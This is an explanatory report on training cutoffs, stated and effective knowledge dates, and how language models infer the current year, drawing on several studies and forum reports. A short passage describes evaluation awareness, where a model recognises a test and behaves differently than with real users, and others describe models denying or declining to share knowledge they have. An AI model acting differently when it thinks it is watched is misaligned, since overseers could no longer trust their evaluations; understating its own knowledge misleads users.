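# Telling language models their training cutoff and the current date

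## Cutoffs, current dates and why a model has no clock

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next in the text it has received. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, which power the chat assistants ChatGPT and Claude, are examples. Developers build such a model from an enormous collection of writing, and the date of the latest material in it is the model's training data cutoff. People go on using the model for months or years after that date, but the model has no internal clock. Developers therefore tell it the current date, its cutoff or both, either in a few words placed before each conversation or through training.

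These details matter mostly for practical reasons. An assistant that has the year wrong will get ages and deadlines wrong, and may present old news as current. Dates also matter to people who test models for safety, because a date is a clue to how a model is being used, including whether it is being tested.

### Fixed weights and a page of text

Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next piece of text across a vast body of documents, and the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. In post-training, the developer trains the model further, for instance on sample conversations and graded answers. Anthropic (2026) explains in its Transparency Hub, which summarises how the company builds and tests its models, that pre-training is meant to give the model language capabilities and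 post-training to make it an effective assistant whose behaviour fits the company's written values for it.

After training, the developer stops adjusting the weights and releases the model, which then produces every answer by the same computation. The weights turn the input text into a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. No step uses the date, so the model computes the same probabilities for the same text in March and in September. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.4* offers customers a "snapshot", a version of the model that they can lock in so that its behaviour stays consistent.

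An ordinary app can read the computer's clock whenever it needs the time, but a language model cannot, even though the computers that run it have clocks. The model has the date and time only if software or a person puts them into the text it reads. They usually go in the system prompt, which is text that the developer or the business running the service places before the conversation, and which the model reads as instructions and background. A user may also mention the date, or a web search may return a page with yesterday's date on it. Otherwise, the model can only guess from what it learned in training.

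Retraining the model every night would solve the problem, but *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), a study of models' knowledge cutoffs, calls retraining prohibitively expensive. It contrasts the static model with Wikipedia, which somebody edits about every two seconds. A developer also can't solve the problem by training the right date into the model once. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company released that model on 5 February 2026 and will not retire it before 5 February 2027. The same weights therefore have to serve for at least a year, and any single "today" learned in training would be wrong on all but one of those days.

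### Five dates

Much of the confusion about cutoffs comes from using one word for several different dates.

The *training data cutoff* is the date of the latest material in the training data. Outsiders can seldom check it because many developers keep their training data secret for competitive reasons.

Outsiders instead get the *stated cutoff*, the date that the developer publishes, usually as a single line on a model's page. It may be the same as the training data cutoff, or it may be an earlier date that the developer considers safer to rely on.

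A user can't learn from either of these what the model knows about a particular subject. Cheng and colleagues coined the term *effective cutoff* for the date up to which a model demonstrably knows a given subject or source. They define it for one source at a time, as the date of the version the model matches most closely, so a single model can have many effective cutoffs. For Wikipedia, they test a model on monthly versions of the same articles and find the month whose text it predicts best. They imagine a layperson who takes tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, unaware that its knowledge of the tax code stops at 2022.

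Such gaps arise even when a developer publishes its date in good faith. Ai2, the institute behind the open Olmo models, describes the same research in *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), which points out that a fresh copy of the web still contains many outdated pages. Software that removes duplicates also affects which version of a page stays in the training data. The gaps were often large in the models that Cheng and colleagues examined.

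The *self-reported cutoff* is the date a model gives when asked where its knowledge ends. The model no longer has its training documents, so it cannot look the date up in them. It predicts the date as it predicts any other reply, possibly using a line in the system prompt or something retained from training. The date can be earlier or later than the true cutoff.

The last of the five dates is the *current date*, the real date on which somebody is using the model. It is the only one that moves forward every day on its own.

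### GPT-5.4 on a timeline

A model's knowledge can already be months out of date when the model is released. OpenAI gives GPT-5.4 a knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2025 and released it 186 days later, on 5 March 2026. The name of the model's snapshot includes the release date, and Nolan (2026) reported the launch in *Fortune* the same day, in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*.

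In *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, dmarkin reported that GPT-5.4 gave its knowledge cutoff as June 2024, fourteen months before the documented date. According to the post, the model cited its system prompt as the authority and declined to "state reliably" anything later. The poster's explanation is that OpenAI adds its own system prompt even to requests that programmers' software sends through the API, and that this prompt contained the wrong month. Another participant reproduced the behaviour and pointed to the documented cutoff.

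A third participant reported getting news up to June 2025 from GPT-5.4 without a web search. One person's informal test can't establish the effective cutoff, but if the report is right, the model's knowledge extended at least a year past the cutoff date it gave.

Suppose now that a user puts a question to GPT-5.4 in early September 2026.

| Date | For GPT-5.4 | Distance from the user's question |
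|---|---|---|
| Self-reported cutoff | June 2024 | about 27 months |
| Effective cutoff | unmeasured; one user got news up to June 2025 | about 15 months, on that user's account |
| Stated cutoff | 31 August 2025 | 12 months |
| Training data cutoff | no separate date from OpenAI | unknown |
| Release (not one of the five) | 5 March 2026 | 6 months |
| Current date | early September 2026 | none |

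If the user asks for the latest version of some programming library, the best answer GPT-5.4 can give from its weights alone is about a year old. Whether it warns the user about this depends on what it knows about its cutoff and the current date. The current date alone is enough to work out somebody's age, and a cutoff alone marks where the model's knowledge stops, but the model needs both to calculate how much time has passed since its training data ended. Both dates also have to be right. Using the June 2024 cutoff from the forum thread would give a gap of more than two years, instead of the one year given by the documented cutoff.

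### Two published dates for one model

The table has no training data cutoff for GPT-5.4 because OpenAI publishes a single date for the model and does not define it on the model's page. The date could mark the very end of the data or the end of the period that the data cover well. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* distinguishes the two, defining the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and the "training data cutoff" as the broader date range of the data used in training.

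Anthropic illustrated its definitions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had trained on public information through July 2025 but considered most reliable only through January of that year. A likely reason for the gap, though Anthropic doesn't spell it out in its definitions, is that people go on writing about an event for years, so a collection that closes in July contains little of what will eventually be written about June.

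The gap between the two dates varies by model, so a user cannot subtract a fixed amount. It is three months for Opus 4.6, but the dates coincide for two models Anthropic released in the summer of 2026, according to its pages *Claude Sonnet 5* and *Claude Opus 5*.

| Model | Reliable knowledge cutoff | Training data cutoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | July 2025 | 6 months |
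| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 | 5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | August 2025 | 3 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | January 2026 | 5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | January 2026 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | January 2026 | none |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | May 2026 | none |

Even when a model's training data cutoff and reliable knowledge cutoff fall in the same month, the model may still have less knowledge of that month than of earlier ones. The reliable cutoff is the developer's judgement, given to the nearest month, and Anthropic's definitions don't set a threshold for "reliable".

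Anthropic has not always distinguished its two dates either. Its public help page, *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, gives each model one date, up to which the company "trained" it. The date is August 2025 for both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. That is the training data cutoff for Opus 4.6, but for Sonnet 4.6 it is the reliable date in the developer documentation, five months before the training data ends. A reader of the help page would conclude that the two models had equally recent training data.

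Anthropic's *Models overview*, where most developers will look, has gone back to giving one cutoff date for the company's newest models. The current edition lists June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and refers readers to the Transparency Hub for the two underlying cutoffs. In early October 2026, the Hub's entries for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 had no cutoff.

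Other large developers publish a single cutoff date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page for the company's current flagship, lists 30 April 2026. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, which covers a model family Google has since superseded, lists January 2025 and recommends using Google's search tool for anything more recent.

Comparing such dates across companies can mislead. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 came out a month apart. Anthropic's comparison table uses the reliable date as the "knowledge cutoff", which is May 2025 for Opus 4.6. OpenAI lists the end of August 2025 for GPT-5.4, so Claude's knowledge looks three months older. But the training data cutoff for Opus 4.6 is also August 2025, and the difference may exist only because the two companies define "knowledge cutoff" differently.

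Anyone who tells a model its cutoff must choose between the date its training data ends and the earlier date up to which its knowledge is reliable. If told the end date, the model may answer confidently about months it has barely seen. The earlier date is more cautious, but the model may then disclaim things it does know, as GPT-5.4 did on a larger scale with its erroneous cutoff of June 2024.

### Tests and real use

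The same dates also matter in evaluation, when a model is being tested and there is no user to serve. Developers evaluate a model before release to predict how it will behave in deployment, when real people use it for real tasks. Anthropic, for example, ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and had another AI model review them for lying, flattery and other misleading behaviour. The results are useful only if Sonnet 5.5 behaves with real users as it did in the simulations.

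That assumption weakens if a model can tell a test from real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic covered it as part of its alignment assessment in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.5. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave with the public.

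A model has no clock and cannot see who is typing, so it has to infer its situation from its training and the text in front of it, including any dates in that text. Anthropic runs some of its evaluations through the API with no added instructions and others with the system prompt of its public chat service. If a developer gave a model the current date in real conversations but left it out of tests, or set test scenarios in the wrong year, the model could notice the difference. A correct date might also help a model notice that a scenario is inconsistent with that date.

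Developers therefore need to know whether telling a model these dates makes it more useful to its users, and whether doing so also helps it recognise a test.

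## How training gives a model a sense of the year, and how far more training can change it

A model that has no date in its input will still usually name a year when asked. It also completes sentences in ways that imply a year, for instance by choosing between "was" and "will be". Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University measured both behaviours, traced them to different stages of training and tried to change them (*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, 2026). They did most of the detailed work on OLMo2, an open family of models whose developer publishes the training data.

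### Two measures of a model's year

The *associative current year* relies on grammar. People write "In 1960 there was" but "In 2060 there will be", and the year at which a writer changes tense gives away roughly when the text was written. A model trained to predict the next word picks up the same pattern. The researchers give a model the words "In 1960 there", read off the probability of each possible next word, and repeat this for other years. The associative current year is the first year in which present or future tense is likelier than past tense:

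associative current year = the smallest year *y* for which P(was) + P(were) < P(is) + P(are) + P(will), after the words "In *y* there"

Suppose that after "In 2022 there", a model gives the past forms a combined probability of 55% and the present and future forms 40%, but after "In 2023 there" it gives them 45% and 50%. Its associative current year is then 2023. The researchers count present and future together because English often uses one for the other, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". The five verb forms account for over 90% of the probability on average in every model they measured this way, so ignoring other words loses little.

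The *declarative current year* is the year a model gives when asked. The researchers give each model ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and average the answers. Base models, which have had only pre-training, continue text instead of answering questions, so the researchers give them openings such as "Today, the year is".

### Verb tense follows the pre-training data

In 13 base models, the associative current year differed from the year of the training data cutoff by 0.85 years on average, or about ten months. A selection:

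| Base model | Training data cutoff | Associative current year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | September 2020 | 2020 |
| GPT-J-6B | September 2020 | 2019 |
| Falcon-RW-7B | January or February 2023 | 2021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 |
| OLMo2-1B | December 2023 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | 2024 |

Four of the 13 models matched the cutoff year, eight were one or two years early, and only OLMo2-7B was late. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error slightly, to 0.75 years, but OLMo2-7B's estimate was then January 2029, five years after its training data ends.

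The same paper reports an average error of 2.71 years for the Wikipedia method of Cheng and colleagues. The comparison is a little unfair, because they were trying to find the effective cutoff for one source, which can be years before the training data cutoff. Verb tense is the better guide only for estimating a training data cutoff that the developer has not disclosed.

The researchers found a similar change of tense with six other sentence openings. They also tried twelve sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The economy was strong in 2021". In both tenses, the probability of these sentences rose as the year approached the cutoff and dropped sharply there.

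To find out where the associative current year comes from, the researchers compared OLMo2 with its own training text. Its developer pre-trained it first on a large general collection of web pages, then on a smaller, curated one. The researchers counted how often each year occurred with each tense in samples from both stages and worked out the year those counts implied. From the first stage to the second, the year implied by the exact phrase "In [year] there" moved from 2020 to 2024. The models' associative current year also moved later, from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller OLMo2 model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one.

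They also found where the larger model stores the pattern. A model represents each piece of text as a vector, a long list of numbers that it recalculates at each layer. At the last piece of the year, a single direction in the vector space carries the information that decides the tense. When the researchers copied the value along this direction from a sentence about one year into a sentence about another, the model's tense changed to fit the copied year. Copying along a random direction had no such effect. They compare the way the model retrieves a tense for a year to the way models recall facts, such as the capital of a country.

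### The stated year comes from post-training

A base model gives unreliable answers about the current year. After the smaller OLMo2 model was pre-trained on data up to 2023, its answers to the ten prompts averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and it assigned only about 6% probability to the year it chose. After supervised fine-tuning on sample conversations, the first step of post-training, it answered 2023 to all ten prompts, with an average probability of 60%. Later post-training steps changed little.

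The most frequent year in the fine-tuning data is also 2023. To test whether this was the cause, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model again on edited data. In one version they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the examples. The resulting model consistently gave 2021, with a probability of 19%, while a control model trained on the unedited data gave 2023, with a probability of 47.5%. Learning to answer questions was therefore enough to make the model settle on one year, but that year rose to 2023 only when the examples included years.

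Eight other versions had all four-digit numbers shifted by a fixed amount, from 35 years back to 200 years forward. Seven of the eight models gave the exact shifted year, and the eighth was off by one. The model trained on examples shifted 200 years forward gave the year as 2223.

To find which parts of the model determine the stated year, the researchers switched off parts of it and checked how the answer changed, as they had done for tense. The parts that mattered varied with the wording of the question. So although the year OLMo2 states and the year its use of tense implies agree to within about a year after fine-tuning, the model arrives at them separately, and changing one need not change the other.

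Commercial models can also be inconsistent about the present. *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports how OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered questions that named a month but no year. The model answered yes to the question in the title, and also when asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December. A person would take "December" to mean the most recent one. The author calls the post low-effort, and the questions demanded one-word answers, so the model could not ask which December was meant.

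### Why the guess tends to be too early

A model that assumed today's date was its training cutoff would always be behind. Many models are even further behind, because the facts they produce most readily are older than their cutoff.

*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) measured this with about 20,000 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Meta's Llama 2 has a training data cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best fitted the facts of 2019. In the OLMo2 study, researchers asked models for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host city of the Winter Olympics or the winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. The base models gave the answer current at their cutoff for 4% of the prompts and a real but outdated one for 81%. After fine-tuning, the models refused to answer 54% of the time and gave the current answer 25%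 of the time.

Users notice the lag too. A programmer reported in May 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4 always seemed to add "2024" to its web searches, in a thread titled *Cursor+Sonnet4 thinks it's 2024?* on the forum of the coding tool Cursor. Anthropic had trained the model on data up to March 2025. Telling it the date seemed to help.

The best-documented cause is old text in new collections. Cheng and colleagues searched the training data of RedPajama, an open model, for copies of Wikipedia articles. The developers had included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but over 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023, mostly from elsewhere on the web. The model's predictions best matched the mid-2019 versions of the articles.

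Another likely cause is that people keep writing about a month long after it ends. Suppose they publish 100 pages about a month's events while it lasts and ten more in every month that follows. Training data collected through the end of June 2025 would then hold 100 pages about June 2025 and 340 about June 2023. Zhao and colleagues similarly believe that Llama 2's training data has too little coverage of the newest facts, though they did not test this. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models*, a tutorial for users, likewise describes models' knowledge as thin on anything "rare, recent, or niche".

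*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) points out that web collections contain more new documents than old ones, because the web keeps growing and people update old pages. That should push a model's sense of the year forward. But a collection with more pages written in 2023 than in 2019 may still have fewer pages *about* 2023, which should push it back. Which effect is stronger may vary by model.

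Post-training could add its own lag. Developers sometimes use an older assistant to write sample conversations, and that assistant may have named an earlier year as the present or given its own, earlier cutoff. A new model trained on those conversations could learn to repeat these statements. This is conjecture, but the OLMo2 experiments make it plausible because they show that the years in fine-tuning data influence the year a model states. The experiments can't isolate the effect of an assistant's remarks about the date, because the researchers removed or shifted every year in the examples.

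### Changing the year after training

The easiest way to correct the year a model assumes is to state the right one in the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on two versions of the smaller OLMo2 model, using the line "The current year is" followed by each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The version with ordinary fine-tuning gave the year in the line in 50.7% of cases. They had fine-tuned the other version with a system prompt saying that the current year was 2023. Although that prompt only ever named one year, the model learned to use whichever year the line contained, and gave it in 94.6% of cases.

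The prompt had almost no effect on verb tense. The associative current year matched the requested year in 1.4% of cases for the ordinary version and 1.7% for the specially trained one, and it always fell between 2019 and 2030.

Besides fine-tuning models on shifted years, the researchers used weight editing, which directly alters a small part of a model to replace a particular fact or association. They made one set of edits to change the stated year and another to change the link between years and tenses. The table shows the results for eight target years. Each cell lists the declarative current year first and the associative current year second.

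| Target year | System prompt, with special training | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit to the stated year | Edit to verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
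| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Each edit changed the measure it was designed to change and barely changed the other. Editing the link between years and tenses brought the associative current year to within six years of every target, but the model still gave the current year as 2022 or 2023. No method reliably moved both the associative year and the stated year.

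Shifting the fine-tuning examples forwards by 6, 18 and 35 years moved the associative current year to 2029, 2040 and 2050, but shifting them backwards left it at 2020 every time. A developer would want to move the year forwards.

Those figures make the method look better than it is, because they record only the first year at which a model favors the future tense over the past. The researchers also scored each model on all the years from 1900 to 2250 using cross-entropy, which measures how little probability a model gives to the correct tense. A perfect model scores 0, and one that always gave both tenses even odds would score about 0.69. The three models with forward shifts scored 0.81, 1.24 and 1.52, so they did worse over the whole range than even odds would. The models with edited tenses scored 0.10 or less. A developer also couldn't use shifted data in a product, because shifting every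 year in the examples teaches the model wrong dates for past events.

Bigger models did not always do better. The researchers repeated the system prompt test on a larger OLMo2 model and on nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families, the largest with 27 billion weights.

| Model | Stated the requested year | Associative current year matched it |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
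| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

A line in the prompt affected the grammar of Qwen3.5-27B's responses in about half of cases. One model is not enough to establish a trend, and the study does not include the large commercial models that most people use.

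The percentages also come from an unusually hard test, with target years from 1900 to 2250. A developer only needs to move a model's year forward by one, two or perhaps three years. Of the eight targets in the table, only 2029 is in the near future, and the system prompt succeeded on both measures for that year. The success rates over all 351 years are weak evidence of how often it would succeed for 2025 or 2026.

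People don't normally ask an assistant to complete "In 2025 there". A model could read the date in its system prompt and calculate somebody's age correctly, yet still tend to put "will be" after a year that has passed. The researchers did not test whether an outdated associative current year causes mistakes in ordinary answers. It might affect what a model writes without working out the date, such as the year Claude Sonnet 4 added to its searches, but that is a guess.

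A different experiment on larger models also found that a date in a prompt only partly controls what a model draws on. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, told models to act as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. OpenAI's GPT-4o complied on 64.7% of questions that asked directly about later events. On questions where a later event mattered only as a cause of something else, it gave the right answer for the earlier date 50.5% of the time. Telling the model to think step by step lowered the second figure to 25.1%, possibly because the reasoning brought up later facts. Having it restate its cutoff first raised the figure to 64.6%.

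Responding as if it were in the past is harder for a model than using the real date, because it has to leave out later facts that it learned in training. To use today's date, it only has to account for the time that has passed since its data ended.

### Training a model to answer for a chosen year

Researchers were trying to build dates into training before chat assistants became common. Dhingra and colleagues started from the problem that the correct ending of a sentence can depend on when it was written. "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" should end with Real Madrid in a text from 2012 and with Juventus in one from 2019. Training usually discards the date of each text, so the model is trained on conflicting answers and has little confidence in any of them.

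They put the date back by adding a prefix such as "year: 2014" to each training example. The model then learned P(*y* | *x*, *t*), the probability of a missing piece of text *y* given its surroundings *x* and the year *t* of the text, where an ordinary model learns P(*y* | *x*). They trained models on news from 2010 to 2018 with and without the prefix and tested them on facts that change over time, scoring the overlap between the model's answer and the right one from 0 to 100. The prefix raised the score from 28.1 to 29.6 for the years covered by the training data and from 19.8 to 22.2 for 2019 and 2020, which the models had not seen. With the prefix, they could also add new data in a thirtieth of the training steps that full retraining took, and the model kept its older knowledge.

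These gains are modest, and somebody still has to supply the current year with each question. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) describes several alternatives from the same period, including separate models for different time spans and training tasks in which a model predicts a document's date.

Zhao and colleagues left the date out and fine-tuned Llama 2 on question-and-answer pairs that were correct for a single target year. They chose 5,000 questions that the model already had some chance of answering correctly, so that it would learn which of its facts to use instead of learning new ones. With 2022 as the target, the model's score on that year's answers rose 62%, from 17.2 to 27.9 out of 100. Its score for matching the right answer from *any* year hardly changed (55.9 to 55.4), so the training made the model choose the recent fact more often without adding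 to the facts it could recall.

Prompting worked nearly as well as fine-tuning. Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question, along with five worked examples, raised the score to 27.4 without any training. Fine-tuning lets users ask questions without adding anything, but it fixes the target year in the weights, so that year becomes outdated as the model ages.

The researchers also tried a more flexible version. For each question, they found the latest year for which the model seemed able to answer correctly, and trained it to name that year before answering. The score for 2022 was slightly lower, at 25.7, but the score for matching any year's answer was the best, at 57.9. This is an early example of training a model to date its own knowledge, a more lasting skill than naming a fixed year.

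### Estimating the current date from the cutoff

A developer can teach a model its cutoff, because that date is settled once the training data are complete and post-training comes afterwards. The date of use keeps moving, so training can at most give the model a habit of estimating it, using a simple sum:

current date = training data cutoff + delay to release + time in use

The delay exists because training, fine-tuning and safety testing take months, as Brave's *API glossary* explains. The delay varies a good deal. The dates for the first five models below come from *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), a list on a private website, so they are less certain than dates published by a developer.

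| Model | Cutoff | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | May 2024 | about 7 months |
| GPT-4.1 | June 2024 | April 2025 | about 10 months |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | August 2025 | about 10 months |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | November 2025 | about 13 months |
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | December 2025 | about 3 months |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | March 2026 | about 6 months |
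| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | November 2025 | about 10 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | February 2026 | about 5 months |

The average delay between a model's training cutoff and its release is about eight months. A model can't learn its own delay from pre-training, because it hasn't been released when the data are collected, and the delays of older models may mislead it. But a developer usually has a release date in mind during post-training and could include that date in the training examples.

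How long a model stays in use is harder to estimate. According to the same list, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, 21 months after its release. In June 2026, Anthropic still listed Claude Opus 3 on its help page, with training data that ended in August 2023, almost three years earlier.

GPT-5.4's training cutoff plus the delay before release gives its release date, early March 2026. If OpenAI keeps the model in service for one year and people use it equally throughout, the average use comes six months after release, so the best single estimate of the current date is early September 2026.

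If the model instead assumed that today was its cutoff date, it would be six to eighteen months behind, and twelve on average. The estimate would be off by at most six months in either direction, and by three on average. If OpenAI kept the model in service for two years, the best estimate would be early March 2027, and the average error would double to six months. The same calculation for Gemini 3 Pro, with one year of service, gives a date around May 2026.

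An estimate like this is good enough to stop a model from treating last year's news as current, but it is too imprecise for working out a deadline or the day of the week. It also stays the same for as long as the model is in service. The model should therefore present it as an estimate, and switch to a reliable date as soon as the conversation contains one.

The OLMo2 experiments suggest that such a habit would be easy to train, since fine-tuning changed the stated year in every version the researchers tried. However, they trained their models to name a fixed year, not to estimate one from a cutoff. A model trained only to say "2026" would give a confident answer that became wrong on 1 January 2027. A developer could avoid that by training on conversations that show the reasoning from cutoff to release to likely date. The developer could also include conversations whose system prompt contains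 a date, so that the model learns to use a date when it has one and to estimate when it doesn't.

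## How far the cutoffs models report differ from what they know

A model that estimates today's date from its cutoff inherits any error in the cutoff. Outdated knowledge can also do harm even when nobody mentions a date. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B about factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. That figure became the EU's biological limit in February 2024, two months after the model's stated cutoff. The model answered from older, less protective American thresholds and gave no hint that they might be out of date.

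To check the cutoff a model reports, researchers need an independent measurement of when its knowledge ends. They can measure this in several ways, and for one model the results differ by more than two years.

### Old and new versions of the same text

Cheng and colleagues measured effective cutoffs with perplexity, a standard score for how much a text surprises a model. For a text of *N* pieces:

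perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × the sum of log P(piece, given all the pieces before it) )

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. A model is better at predicting text that resembles its training data, so such text has a lower perplexity.

The researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month, they averaged the model's perplexity over the opening passages, leaving out the most extreme 5% of values. They took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Newspaper articles don't change after publication, so for news they used 500 New York Times articles from each month and looked for the point where perplexity began to rise.

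The method gave clear answers for three models whose developers had used the Pile, an open text collection from 2020. All three had their lowest perplexity on versions of Wikipedia from around March 2020, the month of the Pile's copy. Later models had a larger gap between the date of their newest training data and the version of Wikipedia they matched best. FalconRW's training data runs to February 2023, but the model best matched Wikipedia as of about January 2020. Its developers had removed every page from Wikipedia's own site, so it had learned the articles from copies on other sites.

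Cheng and colleagues searched the training data and traced such gaps to two causes. New web collections contain old pages, and the software that removes duplicates misses a lot of duplicates, so many copies of an old version can outweigh a single new one. For example, the software left two copies of an article about the Qing dynasty that differed only in their reference numbers, and ten copies of one about the actor Adam Sandler.

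The Pile shows the same effect in reverse, because it includes the March 2020 Wikipedia three times by design. When Pythia, one of the three models, was trained on the Pile without duplicates, it matched an earlier version of Wikipedia, and its perplexity no longer had a sharp minimum. A developer can therefore move a model's effective cutoff forward by repeating the newest version of a source.

The perplexity test needs little data; 100 articles gave the same dates as 5,000. But it requires the probability that the model assigned to each piece of text, which in practice limits it to open models. Van Adrichem and colleagues re-ran it on five more of these. The minimum is often broad, and Cheng and colleagues advise reading it as a spread of dates. Low perplexity shows only that the wording is familiar to the model, which may still be unable to answer a question about the contents.

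### Questions about the news

Pęzik and colleagues tested knowledge more directly, by asking questions. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them. They then selected by hand 1,713 questions that nobody could reliably have answered before the event. A typical example is "On what date did the actor Adan Canto die?" They rejected questions such as what date Cinco de Mayo fell on in 2021.

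Every model got the same instruction, to answer briefly and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 2 by how well they matched the correct answer. On a sample of 500 questions, its grades agreed closely with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

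The researchers sorted the grades by event date and ran a change-point algorithm over them. The algorithm splits the series into segments, each with its own average, and adds another break only if it improves the fit by more than a fixed penalty. A model can therefore have several change points. The table gives the last one for six models.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Last measured change point | Self-report against measurement |
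|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 | 8 months early |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | January 2025 | 15 months early |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 24 months early |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | May 2024 | 6 months early |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | same month |
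| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | September 2023 | 3 months late |

Claude Sonnet 4 reported a training cutoff of April 2024 but knew about later events. On Pęzik and colleagues' public leaderboard, its average grade was 0.54 for events from April 2024 and 1.21 for events from November 2024. Its grades fell to zero by February 2025.

The last change points are more reliable than the earlier ones. Claude Sonnet 4 also has an earlier one in February 2023, where its average grade dropped from 1.25 to 0.93, and Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such breaks may mark separate phases of training. But 18 of the 34 models with any change point have one in January or February 2023, and they come from ten developers, who are unlikely to have all ended a phase of training within the same eight weeks. The questions may get harder from early 2023 onwards, or the developers may have used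 the same web collection.

Guessing adds a little noise to the results. A model that guesses which of two players won a tennis semi-final has a 50% chance of being right. The grading model may also give credit to a plausible wrong answer, such as that the boxer George Foreman was still alive in 2025. In one model the researchers examined, only 20 of 252 answers about events after its cutoff got full marks, too few to hide the drop in scores at the cutoff.

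Refusals are a bigger difficulty, because a model that has learned to decline questions about anything after a certain date looks the same as one that knows nothing after it. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions after its last change point, and GPT-4o declined 99% after its own. The three matching dates for GPT-4o could mean that OpenAI's stated cutoff is accurate, or that the model reliably declines questions about anything later than that cutoff.

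### What a stated cutoff guarantees

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tried to get past GPT-4o's refusals. The model normally gave its cutoff as October 2023 and denied knowing about anything later. Asked when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it said it had no record of a meeting. When the researchers added a system prompt that put its cutoff in November 2023, it answered that the two had met in San Francisco on 15 November, a meeting the two governments did not announce until 8 November.

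The example is suggestive, but the researchers don't treat it as proof. In October, newspapers were already discussing a November visit, and the model could have guessed the day. The example does show that the cutoff in a prompt can change which questions a model will answer.

People who test models as forecasters often ask them to "predict" events that have already happened, because waiting for new ones takes months. They pick events after a model's stated cutoff so that it won't already know the results. Paleka and colleagues warn these testers that a stated cutoff doesn't guarantee this. Developers publish it to tell users when answers may become unreliable, and don't promise that the model knows nothing later. The date may also cover only pre-training, while the user feedback used in post-training is newer.

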